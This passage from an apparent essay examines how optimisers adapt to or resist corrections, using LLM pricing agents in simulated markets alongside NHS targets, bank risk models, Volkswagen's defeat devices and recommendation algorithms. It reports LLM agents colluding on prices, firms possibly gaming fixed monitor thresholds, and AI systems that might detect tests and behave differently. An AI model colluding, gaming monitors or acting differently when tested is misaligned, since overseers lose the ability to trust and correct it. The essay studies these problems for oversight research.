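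The competitive price in this market, at which neither firm would gain by changing its price alone, is 1.47. A monopolist would charge 1.93. When the instructions told the models not to undermine profitability, prices averaged 1.73. Adding a warning that the market was under surveillance brought the average down to 1.58. A penalty for persistent overpricing brought it down to 1.51. In each round the penalty reduced a firm's profit by

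*φX*,

where *X* is the overcharge the firm has accumulated and *φ* is a probability of detection that depends on how high market prices are. If the aim was to reach the competitive price, the warning fell 43 per cent short of the intended gain and the penalty 14 per cent short.

The firms never learned the formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they had noticed a regulator. They saw only that high prices brought in less money, so they lowered their prices. The penalty had changed the score they were pursuing, so they carried out the correction by continuing to pursue it. In many of the earlier cases, adaptation had undone the correction.

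Garra's last correction was a third seller that charged random prices around the old competitive level. Prices fell to 1.33, below the competitive level of 1.38 for the enlarged market. Some of that fall comes from having an extra competitor. Garra calls the results exploratory, since they come from one model and seven runs of each arrangement. With different instructions that mentioned the benefits of undercutting, prices began at 1.40, below the old competitive level, and rose to 1.45 after the warning. The rise may be chance, but a warning written for one kind of agent could conceivably move another's prices in the wrong direction.

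In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in a market where two firms choose how much of two goods to produce. Such firms can collude by dividing the market so that each dominates one good. The researchers tested three models in six pairings and ran 90 markets under each of three regimes. With no rule, 50 per cent of the markets ended in severe collusion. When each firm's written instructions prohibited collusion, the share was 44.4 per cent, which was not a reliable improvement. GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the prohibition than without it. When a separate program monitored the market and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions, the share fell to 5.6 per cent.

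The reasoning behind the penalties is that collusion stops paying when

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*,

where Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding, *p* the chance that the evidence triggers a sanction, and *S* the expected loss if it does. If collusion is worth 100 and the chance is one in two, the sanction has to cost at least 200. A written prohibition with nothing behind it leaves *S* at zero. The program's fines started at 35 per cent of a firm's profit for the round and rose to all of it.

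The figures may overstate the success, because the researchers graded collusion by much the same signs that the program watched for, namely firms that specialised in one good and goods that one firm dominated. A firm that spread its production just enough to avoid a fine would also have improved its grade, even if it had not begun to compete. Total profits were 16 per cent lower than with no rule, which is consistent with more competition, but fines also reduce profits. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds. Nearly a quarter of the markets still ended in strong or severe collusion.

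Penalties have also failed to prevent collusion. In a price-setting experiment in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a language model acted as a warden and set the fines. The warden generally had only a minor effect on collusion, and with some instructions to the firms it did not help at all. The fines usually came to a few per cent of overall profit, which may have been too little. But a low total does not show that a penalty is too weak, because firms rarely have to pay one that works. Garra's successful penalty also took less than 5 per cent of profit by the end. The studies used different markets, models and ways of setting fines, so it is not clear which difference explains their results.

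High prices need not come from a cartel. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) counts firms as colluding only if one would respond to the other's price cut by retaliating until the cut was no longer profitable. Prices can also stay high because the agents misread their market, which calls for a different remedy. Garra's data do not rule this out. The firms with higher prices mostly repeated their own last price and responded to their rival less than the firms with lower prices did, the reverse of what Fish and colleagues had found. If those firms were only repeating prices out of habit, the regulator had no agreement to break up.

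### Correcting collusion after it has formed

In *Institutional AI*, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average, before the firms had established much of an arrangement. Christiano's large repairs come late, when the systems are well established, and *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tests corrections made at that stage. The experimenters let language models form a collusive arrangement, save its history, and restart the market from the same point under different corrections. The collusion can persist after they remove the incentive for it and after they replace one of the partners. This resembles Critch's robust processes, and it can happen without any member trying to keep the collusion going.

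Changing the make-up of the market more thoroughly may work better. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), collusion raised prices by 22 per cent with two language-model sellers and 36 per cent with three, but by only 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. It broke down altogether when a language model faced a simpler learning algorithm that could not interpret its signals. A regulator could therefore try to keep markets large and varied. But prices rose more with three sellers than with two, so a regulator who cautiously added one competitor might have wrongly concluded that the approach does not work.

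All these results come from small simulations. The markets have between two and five sellers, and most of the studies use only a handful of models, so they cannot show whether the same penalties would work on millions of systems that copy, supply and depend on one another. The experimenters also have powers that no government has. They can read a firm's written plans, rewind the market and try again, and fine a firm its whole profit without an appeal. The firms can choose only prices or quantities. They cannot spend their profits on lobbying or move to a country with looser rules, as the companies do in Critch's story, so these experiments could not detect such opposition even if the models would resist in these ways when given the chance.

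The experiments also leave out the dependency that Clarke described, because no one needs what these firms produce. The program in *Institutional AI* could suspend a firm and force its production to zero without depriving any customers.

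## Hospitals, banks and car makers under revised targets

No regulator can suspend a country's hospitals or banks as the program suspended firms in the simulated markets, and hospitals, banks and car makers all employ lawyers and lobbyists. Their history can therefore show the dependency and opposition that the experiments left out. They are also useful cases because somebody eventually checked their results in a way that the optimisers did not control, by counting deaths or loan defaults, or by measuring the exhaust gases of cars on ordinary roads.

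### English hospitals and waiting times

For about forty years, patients in England's tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) had faced long waits for planned operations. The maximum wait in the 1990s was 18 months, but managers who missed it faced no strong penalty. In 2000 the government announced that the maximum would fall in steps. According to the Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, it fell from 18 months in 2000 to 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. Other targets required ambulances to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes and emergency departments to deal with patients within four hours.

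From 2001 the government also published a yearly star rating for each NHS organisation, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers of poorly rated organisations could lose their jobs under this regime, which critics called "targets and terror".

Reported performance improved sharply. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, record that the share of emergency patients staying longer than four hours fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. Before the ratings, some ambulance services reached as few as 40 per cent of life-threatening calls in time, but afterwards the worst reached nearly 70 per cent. By March 2003 virtually nobody in England had waited more than a year for planned admission, while the shares in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no such regime, were 10, 16 and 22 per cent.

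Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, and some records had a suspicious spike at exactly eight minutes. Hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds, because a separate target required a bed within 12 hours. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

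These were all adaptations, since the managers did not try to have the rule withdrawn. The studies that Bevan and Hood reviewed found gaming in 7 to 33 per cent of the organisations examined, but nobody had audited the figures systematically, so the true extent is unknown.

Patient surveys provide a partial check on the hospitals' figures. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts reported that they had dealt with 90 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said this was their experience. Two years later, the official figure was 96 per cent and the survey figure 77 per cent. Hospitals seem to have overstated their performance considerably in both years, but the survey results also improved.

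### What the targets did for patients

A comparison with Scotland gives a better estimate of the improvement. England and Scotland shared a health policy until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own. Scotland kept a 12-month guarantee but did not publish each hospital's waits or punish managers over them. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) used hospital records from 1997 to 2004 to compare how waits changed in the two countries.

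The targets cut the average English wait by an estimated 13 days. The wait at the 90th percentile, which nine patients in ten do not exceed, fell by 55 days. English hospitals also increased planned admissions by 11 per cent relative to Scottish hospitals, with no sign that they had neglected emergency patients. The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, and by 2.1 points among emergency heart attack patients.

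These estimates are differences between England and Scotland, and much of the estimated gain comes from waits lengthening in Scotland. After allowing for a common trend, the 90th percentile wait rose by about 48 days in Scotland and fell by about 7 in England. The estimate of 55 days is right only if English waits would otherwise have lengthened as Scottish ones did. Propper and colleagues think this likely, because waits developed similarly in Wales and Northern Ireland. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), by the same team, found that the comparison gives different results with published and unpublished records, although England's share of long waits fell relative to Scotland's with both.

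English hospitals also manipulated their lists. Patients whom a hospital suspended or removed from its list did not count towards the target. When the share of patients about to exceed the limit rose by one percentage point, a hospital's suspensions rose by about 2 per cent and its removals by nearly 3 per cent. Propper and colleagues concluded that this was probably either better management of the lists or too small to affect overall outcomes. But they acknowledged that their death rates cover only treated patients. The rates therefore exclude anyone who dropped off the list and never had the operation.

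The evidence of benefit is stronger for emergency care. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) studied the four-hour target by comparing the actual distribution of patients' departure times, which bunched around the deadline, with the smoother one expected without a deadline. They found that the target shortened affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated these patients more intensively and admitted more of them, and mortality fell by 14 per cent.

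The gain is proportionally smaller over a full year. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* estimates that the target cut the risk of death within a year by 0.3 percentage points, from 9 to 8.7 per cent. Because the target affected so many people, this implies about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone. The cost was £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of life in good health, broadly in line with other treatments the NHS funds.

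When a cluster of patients leaves after three hours and fifty-five minutes, just before the deadline, clerks may have altered the times or doctors may have hurried. Death rates help to separate the two explanations, because altering recorded times does not save lives. Some clerks may well have altered them, but the benefit to patients was large enough to show up in death rates.

The target probably worked partly because waiting is dangerous. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk* reports English data on more than 5 million patients, with one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival. This correlation cannot prove that the delays caused the deaths, but it agrees with Gruber and colleagues' estimate. A hospital that actually shortened waits to score well would have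 saved lives. The eye clinic's target had no such connection to the patients who went blind, because it counted only first appointments.

Popular support may also have helped, since Propper and colleagues suggest that staff already saw long waits as a problem. They suggest too that announcing the schedule years ahead encouraged hospitals to reorganise rather than look for quick fixes, and that extra money made reorganising easier. A government that copied the targets without the money might get more gaming and less improvement.

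### Correcting the gaming itself

If a target produces both improvement and gaming, a government could try to reduce the gaming and keep the target. Bevan and Hood proposed that officials publish their methods in advance but keep some details unpredictable, such as which period or records they would check, just as a driver may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is on. They also wanted an independent body to audit the data, and more in-person visits.

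They illustrate the value of keeping a measure secret with Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check on death rates, applied to old records, would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, so if he had known the threshold, he would probably have stayed below it. A measure that works well on past data can therefore fail once the people it covers know about it, as in the models of performative prediction.

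The government did little to adopt these proposals at the time. It planned to abolish star ratings, but the replacement relied more on hospitals' self-assessments and less on visits, which Bevan and Hood thought weakened auditing. They compared the central authorities to Admiral Nelson, who put his telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal. Ministers also benefited from good figures, so they had little reason to investigate them and were, in Christiano's terms, optimising the proxy they were repairing.

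The next large change under discussion was to drop the four-hour target. In 2022, Black warned in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* that NHS England, which runs the service, was planning to abolish it despite growing evidence that long waits kill. A target can have critics with good motives, such as doctors who object to treating a minor injury ahead of a serious illness to meet it. Their criticism would count as opposition, but it might also be right, so whether a correction survives does not settle whether it should.

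### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks use capital, which is money from their owners, to absorb losses when borrowers fail to repay. Because governments tend to rescue failing banks, banks have an incentive to hold less capital than is best for society, so regulators set a minimum. The first international standard, agreed in Basel in 1988, sorted assets into a few broad classes and set a fixed capital requirement for each. Within a class, a risky loan earned more interest than a safe one but needed no more capital, which encouraged banks to make riskier loans.

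A revised standard, Basel II, was meant to correct this. From 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate the risk of each loan, most importantly the probability that the borrower would default within a year. Regulators now judged the optimiser, the bank, by a measure it produced itself, and a lower estimate reduced the capital it needed.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the new method. Supervisors had to approve these banks' models first, so the banks moved their loans over in stages. During this period, two banks that lent to the same firm might both estimate its probability of default, although only one bank's capital depended on its estimate. Both were predicting the same event, so their estimates should have been similar.

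However, banks reported a probability of default 22 to 29 per cent lower for the same firm in the same year when that figure determined their capital requirement. This reduced the requirement for the median loan by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. The banks did not charge these borrowers less interest, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than reported. Underreporting was greatest where banks had the most to gain, at banks short of capital and for firms with a low reported risk, where a small reduction saves the most capital. Behn and colleagues calculated that the capital requirement for loans under the new method would have been €34.7 billion (76 per cent) higher if it had reflected actual default rates.

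Banks could have produced this result without falsifying anything. Estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when their loans moved to the new method, and most of the extra error came with new lending. In 2010 the models underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues think the models' performance changed with banks' incentives, as Goodhart's law would predict. Selection is one possible explanation, which they do not test. If a model happens to underestimate the risk of some firms, loans to those firms require less capital, and a bank that makes more of them will hold more loans whose risk is underestimated.

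Supervisors would have struggled to catch this. Many banks had over 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors lacked the resources to examine them all at once. Even perfect access to the models might not have helped much. A bank that lends to 1,000 firms and reports a default probability of 0.38 per cent for each, the median in the German data, should expect about 3.8 defaults a year. If the true probability is a quarter higher, the expected number rises to about 4.8, but in a typical year chance moves the number by about two in either direction. Behn and colleagues could detect the bias because they pooled thousands of loans from many banks over several years.

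### A floor that arrived slowly

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets the international standards, responded in December 2017 by setting a floor for banks' risk-weighted assets. A bank using its own estimates could not report a total below 72.5 per cent of what the fixed charges would give. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from optimistic models, and supervisors can apply it without working out which models are wrong.

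The floor's effect depends heavily on its level. In the German data, the banks' models required about €46 billion of capital, and actual defaults implied about €80 billion. This illustration assumes that the fixed charges would also have required €80 billion. A floor of 72.5 per cent would then have raised the requirement to about €58 billion, recovering only a little over a third of the shortfall. A floor of 55 per cent would have changed nothing, because it would have come to €44 billion, less than the models already required. Above the floor, banks could continue to underreport.

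Behn and colleagues say in their 2021 paper that their findings support efforts to limit banks' discretion over models. But in a research brief published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, they object that the new standard still relies on models and adds further complexity, which they think is unlikely to make banks safer. They would prefer simpler rules, though the 1988 standard was simple and banks learned to exploit it.

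Up to this point, the banks had only adapted. An optimistic estimate saves a bank capital whether or not the rule changes, so it isn't evidence that the bank wants to overturn it. In 2016 the committee had considered setting the floor between 60 and 90 per cent. European banks, many of which depended heavily on their models, argued that the floor would penalise safe lending, and French and German officials held out for a lower floor or none. By contrast with optimistic estimates, lobbying for a lower floor benefits a bank only by weakening the correction, so it counts as opposition by the earlier test. The bankers may have sincerely believed their argument, and they may have been right about some very safe mortgages.

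The committee planned to phase in the floor between 2022 and 2027, but delayed it by a year during the pandemic so that banks and supervisors could deal with the emergency. The European Union's floor started at 50 per cent in January 2025, rises to 55 per cent in 2026 and reaches 72.5 per cent only in 2030. Some lower charges for mortgages and for companies without credit ratings can last until the end of 2032. Britain postponed its start until January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do.

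American regulators proposed in July 2023 to stop large banks from using their own models to set capital for credit risk. Banks campaigned publicly against the proposal, including with television advertisements. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a weaker version, which would have raised capital at the largest banks by 9 per cent instead of 19 per cent. He left that post in February 2025 before completing the rule.

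Lobbying was only one cause of these delays. The pandemic was another, unrelated to resistance, and Britain's postponement resembles the competition between countries in Critch's story. Still, correction was slow and partial. The floor will reach its full level in Europe more than twenty years after the financial crisis that prompted it.

### Diesel cars on the test bench and on the road

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. European law limits how much a new car may emit per kilometre. For many years, officials measured these emissions only in a laboratory, on a fixed cycle of about 20 minutes with gentle acceleration. Car makers knew the cycle in advance and could design engines to do well on it.

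The European Union reduced the limit for diesel cars from 250 milligrams per kilometre in 2005 to 180 in 2009 and 80 in 2014. In 2017 Germany's environment agency published estimates of what the cars emitted in actual driving:

| Introduced | Legal limit (mg/km) | Average on the road (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 250 | 674 |
| 2009 | 180 | 906 |
| 2014 | 80 | 507 |

The second of these limits appears to have failed completely. Road emissions rose by a third from 674, whereas a fall in proportion to the limit would have brought them down to about 485. By the measure introduced earlier, the response cancelled more than the intended gain, unless emissions would have risen further without the new limit. The 2014 limit had some effect, but cars still emitted about six times as much as it allowed.

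Engineers could produce much of this gap without secret software, by tuning an engine so that its exhaust treatment worked well at the temperatures and speeds of the test and less well elsewhere, which saved fuel or protected parts. Volkswagen went further and installed software that could recognise a laboratory test and clean the exhaust properly only while it lasted. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University tested diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments. They reported in May 2014 that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company of cheating, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The scandal has cost the company over €30 billion.

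European officials had been preparing a road test since 2011, and the scandal gave them the political support to finish it. From September 2017, new models had to pass a test on public roads with instruments on the exhaust pipe, and from September 2019 all new cars had to. Traffic, weather and the driver make each trip different, so a maker can no longer tune an engine to a single known test cycle.

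The industry and several governments fought over how strict the test would be. In October 2015, weeks after the scandal broke, member states agreed that cars on the road could at first emit 168 milligrams, which was 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and later 1.5 times the limit. The European Commission had wanted stricter limits. The opposition weakened the correction but did not stop it, since even 168 milligrams was far below what most diesels were emitting.

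Independent road tests suggest that the correction worked. The German motoring club ADAC reported in 2019 that diesels approved under the new rules emitted on average about 76 per cent less nitrogen oxide than those approved shortly before, and about 85 per cent less than cars built to the 2009 limit. Engineers already knew how to clean the exhaust, and the new rules required them to do it on the road. However, makers could exploit the new test's exclusion of extreme temperatures and very fast driving, and the test did not cover the millions of older cars still in use.

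Opposition to a later, stricter proposal was more successful. In 2022 the Commission proposed a package of rules that would have lowered the diesel limit to 60 milligrams. Eight governments, including France and Italy, objected to the package, and the law adopted in 2024 left the limit at 80. However, nobody reversed the road test. An industry may find it easier to prevent a new rule than to remove one it has already spent money to meet.

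### Why some corrections held

Independent measurement mattered in all three cases, but its value depended on how soon it produced a clear result. A road test takes an afternoon. Deaths take longer to analyse, but emergency departments treat so many people that researchers can detect a small change in the death rate. Loan defaults are rare and arrive late, and a recession may have caused them, so a German supervisor who counted every default might not know for years whether one bank's model was too optimistic.

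Penalties did most good where the measure was hard to fake. The threat of dismissal led hospitals to shorten their waits, but it also led ambulance services to alter their records, because nobody regularly checked them. Volkswagen faced large penalties for cheating long before 2015, but it seems to have thought it would not be caught. This fits the condition in the simulated markets that a sanction must be large enough after allowing for the chance of detection. If a government raises penalties without improving its measurements, organisations may just get better at hiding their cheating.

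A measure closer to the goal helps even more, because exploiting it moves the optimiser some way towards the goal. The cheapest reliable way to pass a road test was to build a car that was cleaner on the road. Shortening stays in the emergency department helped patients, whatever the manager's motives. The bank floor differs because it works only by limiting how much a bank can save by using a bad model. Its fixed charges reflect the risk of a particular loan less accurately than a good model would.

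Opposition depended on who stood to lose. The waiting-time targets threatened some managers' careers, but those managers worked for the government that set the targets, and the public wanted shorter waits. Banks and car makers had far more influence. The car industry lost its argument when the public was angry and could easily understand what it had done. Capital rules, by contrast, are obscure, and their benefits appear mainly in a crisis. By the time regulators agreed on the floor, nearly ten years had passed since the last one. This is ordinary regulatory capture, which can happen without bribery or deception.

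### How far the comparison extends to AI

Hospitals, banks and car makers all exploited their targets, yet two of the three served the goal better after the correction. This is evidence that an exploited proxy can still be useful. It is also evidence against a strong form of Christiano's claim, in which powerful optimisers defeat every large correction. But this is a small selection of cases, and researchers know about them partly because somebody discovered the gaming, so it leaves out faults that nobody has found.

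The organisations in these cases adapted slowly enough for officials to publish a rule, observe the response and revise it. A car model stays on sale for years, and the NHS had a year or more between steps of its waiting-time target. An AI system could search for new exploits continuously, and a developer could install what it found in every copy of the system overnight. If a regulator needed two years to introduce a test, the system could have adapted many times before the test began.

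Supervisors also had few organisations to oversee. The English targets covered about 600 NHS organisations, and only 45 German banks used the new models, but supervisors had trouble keeping up with even so few. Christiano imagines millions of interacting optimisers. Inspectors could not check that many one by one, although a single test could cover all the copies of one system.

The hardest difference to overcome is that people may not be able to detect an AI system's faults without understanding how it works. Investigators didn't need to read Volkswagen's software to discover that its cars were polluting, because instruments in the exhaust pipe measured the emissions directly. There may be no such instrument for an AI system that gives legal advice or plans public spending. Volkswagen's engineers also had to write software to recognise one fixed test, whereas a capable AI system might learn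 for itself to distinguish many kinds of test from ordinary use. Some of the models described earlier similarly gave acceptable answers to standard questions and misaligned ones elsewhere.

Of the three cases, bank models are the closest to Christiano's concern. They contained thousands of parameters, and their errors favoured the banks financially, perhaps without anyone planning it. Supervisors could not follow the details, so they turned to a blunt limit. The banks' owners and managers, not the models, then worked to weaken that limit. If AI developers behave like banks, they may organise opposition to correcting AI systems long before any system can oppose correction itself.

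## Attempts to correct recommendation algorithms

Social media companies already run powerful learning systems and have changed what those systems optimise many times. A recommendation algorithm selects and orders the posts or videos each person sees. It is one of several optimisers on a platform. Creators make more of whatever spreads, advertisers pay for people's attention, and product teams try to raise the figures their managers watch. Each responds to the others, so these platforms are the nearest widely used example of the interacting optimisers that Christiano describes. But people still choose what the algorithm optimises, and they can change it quickly.

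### How a ranking score works

Most feeds rank posts by predicted engagement. The algorithm estimates the chance that a particular user will like a post, comment on it, share it and so on. It then multiplies each chance *p* by a weight *w* and adds the results:

score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> + …

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and spending at least two minutes on it.

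Suppose two posts compete for the top of a feed. The chances in this table are invented.

| Post | Like | Emoji reaction | Comment | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 5, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo of a new baby | 30% | 4% | 1% | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| A stranger's attack on a politician | 5% | 5% | 4% | 0.14 | 1.50 |

The photo ranks well ahead with equal weights, but the attack ranks first with the second set, although the user's chances of responding to each post have not changed. The second set contains the points that Facebook gave to a like, an emoji reaction and a significant comment in 2018, as Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents. Facebook also multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the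 same group or strangers, so the photo might still have come first in practice.

With the second set of weights, one more comment per hundred viewers counts as much as thirty more likes. A publisher who has never seen the formula can discover this by noticing which posts spread. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) therefore treats engagement ranking as a selection environment. People who post learn what spreads, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone, including users who would never have clicked on the posts that started the process.

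### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017 Facebook began to give emoji reactions, such as "love" and "angry", five times the weight of a like, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merril and Oremus, 2021). One staff member warned early on that controversial posts might come to outnumber agreeable ones, as The Week recounts in *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

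Facebook made a larger change in January 2018. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that product managers would help people interact with friends and family instead of helping them find relevant content. The new measure was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Zuckerberg cited research that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. This correction replaced one proxy with another that was supposed to be closer to the goal.

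Facebook had a second, less publicised motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. According to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company came up with the plan for MSI quickly that December. Comments congratulating friends serve both motives, but a measure that counts comments also counts insults to strangers, which serve only the second.

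The change worked commercially. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as the company had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. However, in repeated surveys by data scientists that summer, many users felt their feeds had got worse.

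Publishers and political parties had begun to adapt to Facebook's algorithm. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading best. A BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals did poorly. In April 2019 Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had shifted from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative, by its own estimate, because of the algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid making them but used what worked.

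These accounts come from people who had reason to blame the algorithm for their own choices. The wider figures are also hard to interpret. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but that period began with clashes over Catalan independence in the autumn of 2017, before MSI existed.

Some of those affected also tried to get Facebook to soften the change. Senior Republicans complained to Facebook executives in June 2018. Peretti had an interest too, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of the year. By the test used earlier, such pressure is closer to opposition than to adaptation. But Peretti seems to have been right, and Facebook's data scientists used his complaint as evidence in their warnings.

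### The repairs Facebook accepted and refused

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Colleagues later focused on "downstream MSI", a part of the ranking formula that promoted a post if the algorithm predicted that people further down the chain of shares would share or comment on it. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in the spring of 2020.

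Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the fix to other content. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Christiano's fifth premise is that the search for repairs will have its own measurable target. In this case the target was MSI, the proxy that needed repair. Suppose a feed produces 100 points of MSI a day and 20 of them come from quarrels. A repair that prevents half the quarrels lowers MSI by 10 per cent, unless friendlier interactions replace them. A more effective repair would lower MSI further, and so look worse by that measure. Zuckerberg's refusal was opposition under the definitions used here, because he acted to prevent a correction, though he may have believed that a loss of interactions would be bad for users.

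Facebook later moved some way towards what its staff had wanted. In August 2021 it said it was gradually expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. It was responding to user surveys and to criticism of how protesters had used the platform before the attack on the US Capitol that January. According to a commentary from the Cato Institute, Facebook also eventually cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. The commentary adds that people had used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the higher weight on reactions had promoted far more affection than anger overall. That average is weak evidence about political posts, where the mix may have been quite different.

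Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied to the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. This is a fair answer to those who blame MSI for polarisation in general, but it does not explain why the company rejected a fix its own experts recommended. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and Facebook employed a team to deal with them.

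James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, thought the platform had grown so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. This resembles Christiano's fourth premise, that systems outgrow human understanding. However, Facebook's staff noticed the fault within months, explained it in ordinary language and found a fix that did well in early tests, but they lacked the authority to use it widely.

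### YouTube's successive targets

YouTube has changed its main target at least twice. It once relied heavily on clicks, but in 2011 it found that people often clicked on a video and did not watch it. A tennis fan looking for match highlights might click on several videos of people discussing the match before finding the footage. YouTube says in its history of the system that it added watch time in 2012, and that views immediately fell by 20 per cent. Later it decided that watch time was flawed too, because people sometimes regretted what they had stayed up to watch. It began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

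With some invented figures, each measure picks a different winner:

| Video | Clicks | Minutes watched | Valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match "highlights" with no footage | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Late-night compilation | 400 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Language lesson | 300 | 3,600 | 2,700 |

This looks like a proxy treadmill, but the proxy improved. Creators can still seek high ratings, but to get five stars they have to please people who have seen the video, whereas a misleading title is enough to get a click.

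Few viewers fill in surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict everyone's ratings. YouTube holds back some real survey answers to check the model's predictions. This tests how accurately the model predicts ratings, but not whether the ratings are a good guide to what YouTube should recommend. For example, YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

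In 2019 YouTube began to recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, such as those promoting miracle cures. Human evaluators judge a sample of videos using public guidelines, and a model extends their judgements to the rest. YouTube expected the change to affect less than 1 per cent of its content. It later reported that people in the United States spent 70 per cent less time watching borderline videos that it had recommended from channels they did not subscribe to.

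YouTube's figure of a 70 per cent cut excludes borderline viewing that came through subscriptions, searches and links from other sites. If the recommendations it covers had supplied 40 per cent of all borderline viewing, the cut would have reduced the total by 28 per cent. If YouTube used the same model to demote videos and to count them, the figure would also miss every borderline video that the model had failed to recognise.

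Outsiders have not been able to settle the matter. Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* notes that there is little public evidence for YouTube's figures. It reports research that most users do not see hateful videos, though the site can strengthen existing hateful echo chambers. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, 2024) compares two kinds of study. Bots that blindly follow recommendations receive ideologically biased ones, but studies that track real people for months find that on average they do not watch more radical content over time, and that those who watch it also tend to consume it elsewhere. Neither kind of study supports the early claims that YouTube was radicalising people on a large scale.

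These findings are reassuring about YouTube in general, but they do not show that the 2019 correction caused the improvement. If the algorithm never radicalised many people, there was less to correct. To verify the 70 per cent figure, researchers would need YouTube's own list of borderline videos and viewing records from before and after the change.

### Experiments that change people's feeds

Experiments can separate the effect of ranking from the effect of users' own choices. In February 2023 Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users. They also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each user followed, and asked the users about all the tweets without separating the two sets.

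The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological set, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 SD each, and left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17 SD. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, by 0.06 SD, but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so it raised the company's measure while showing users political tweets they wanted less.

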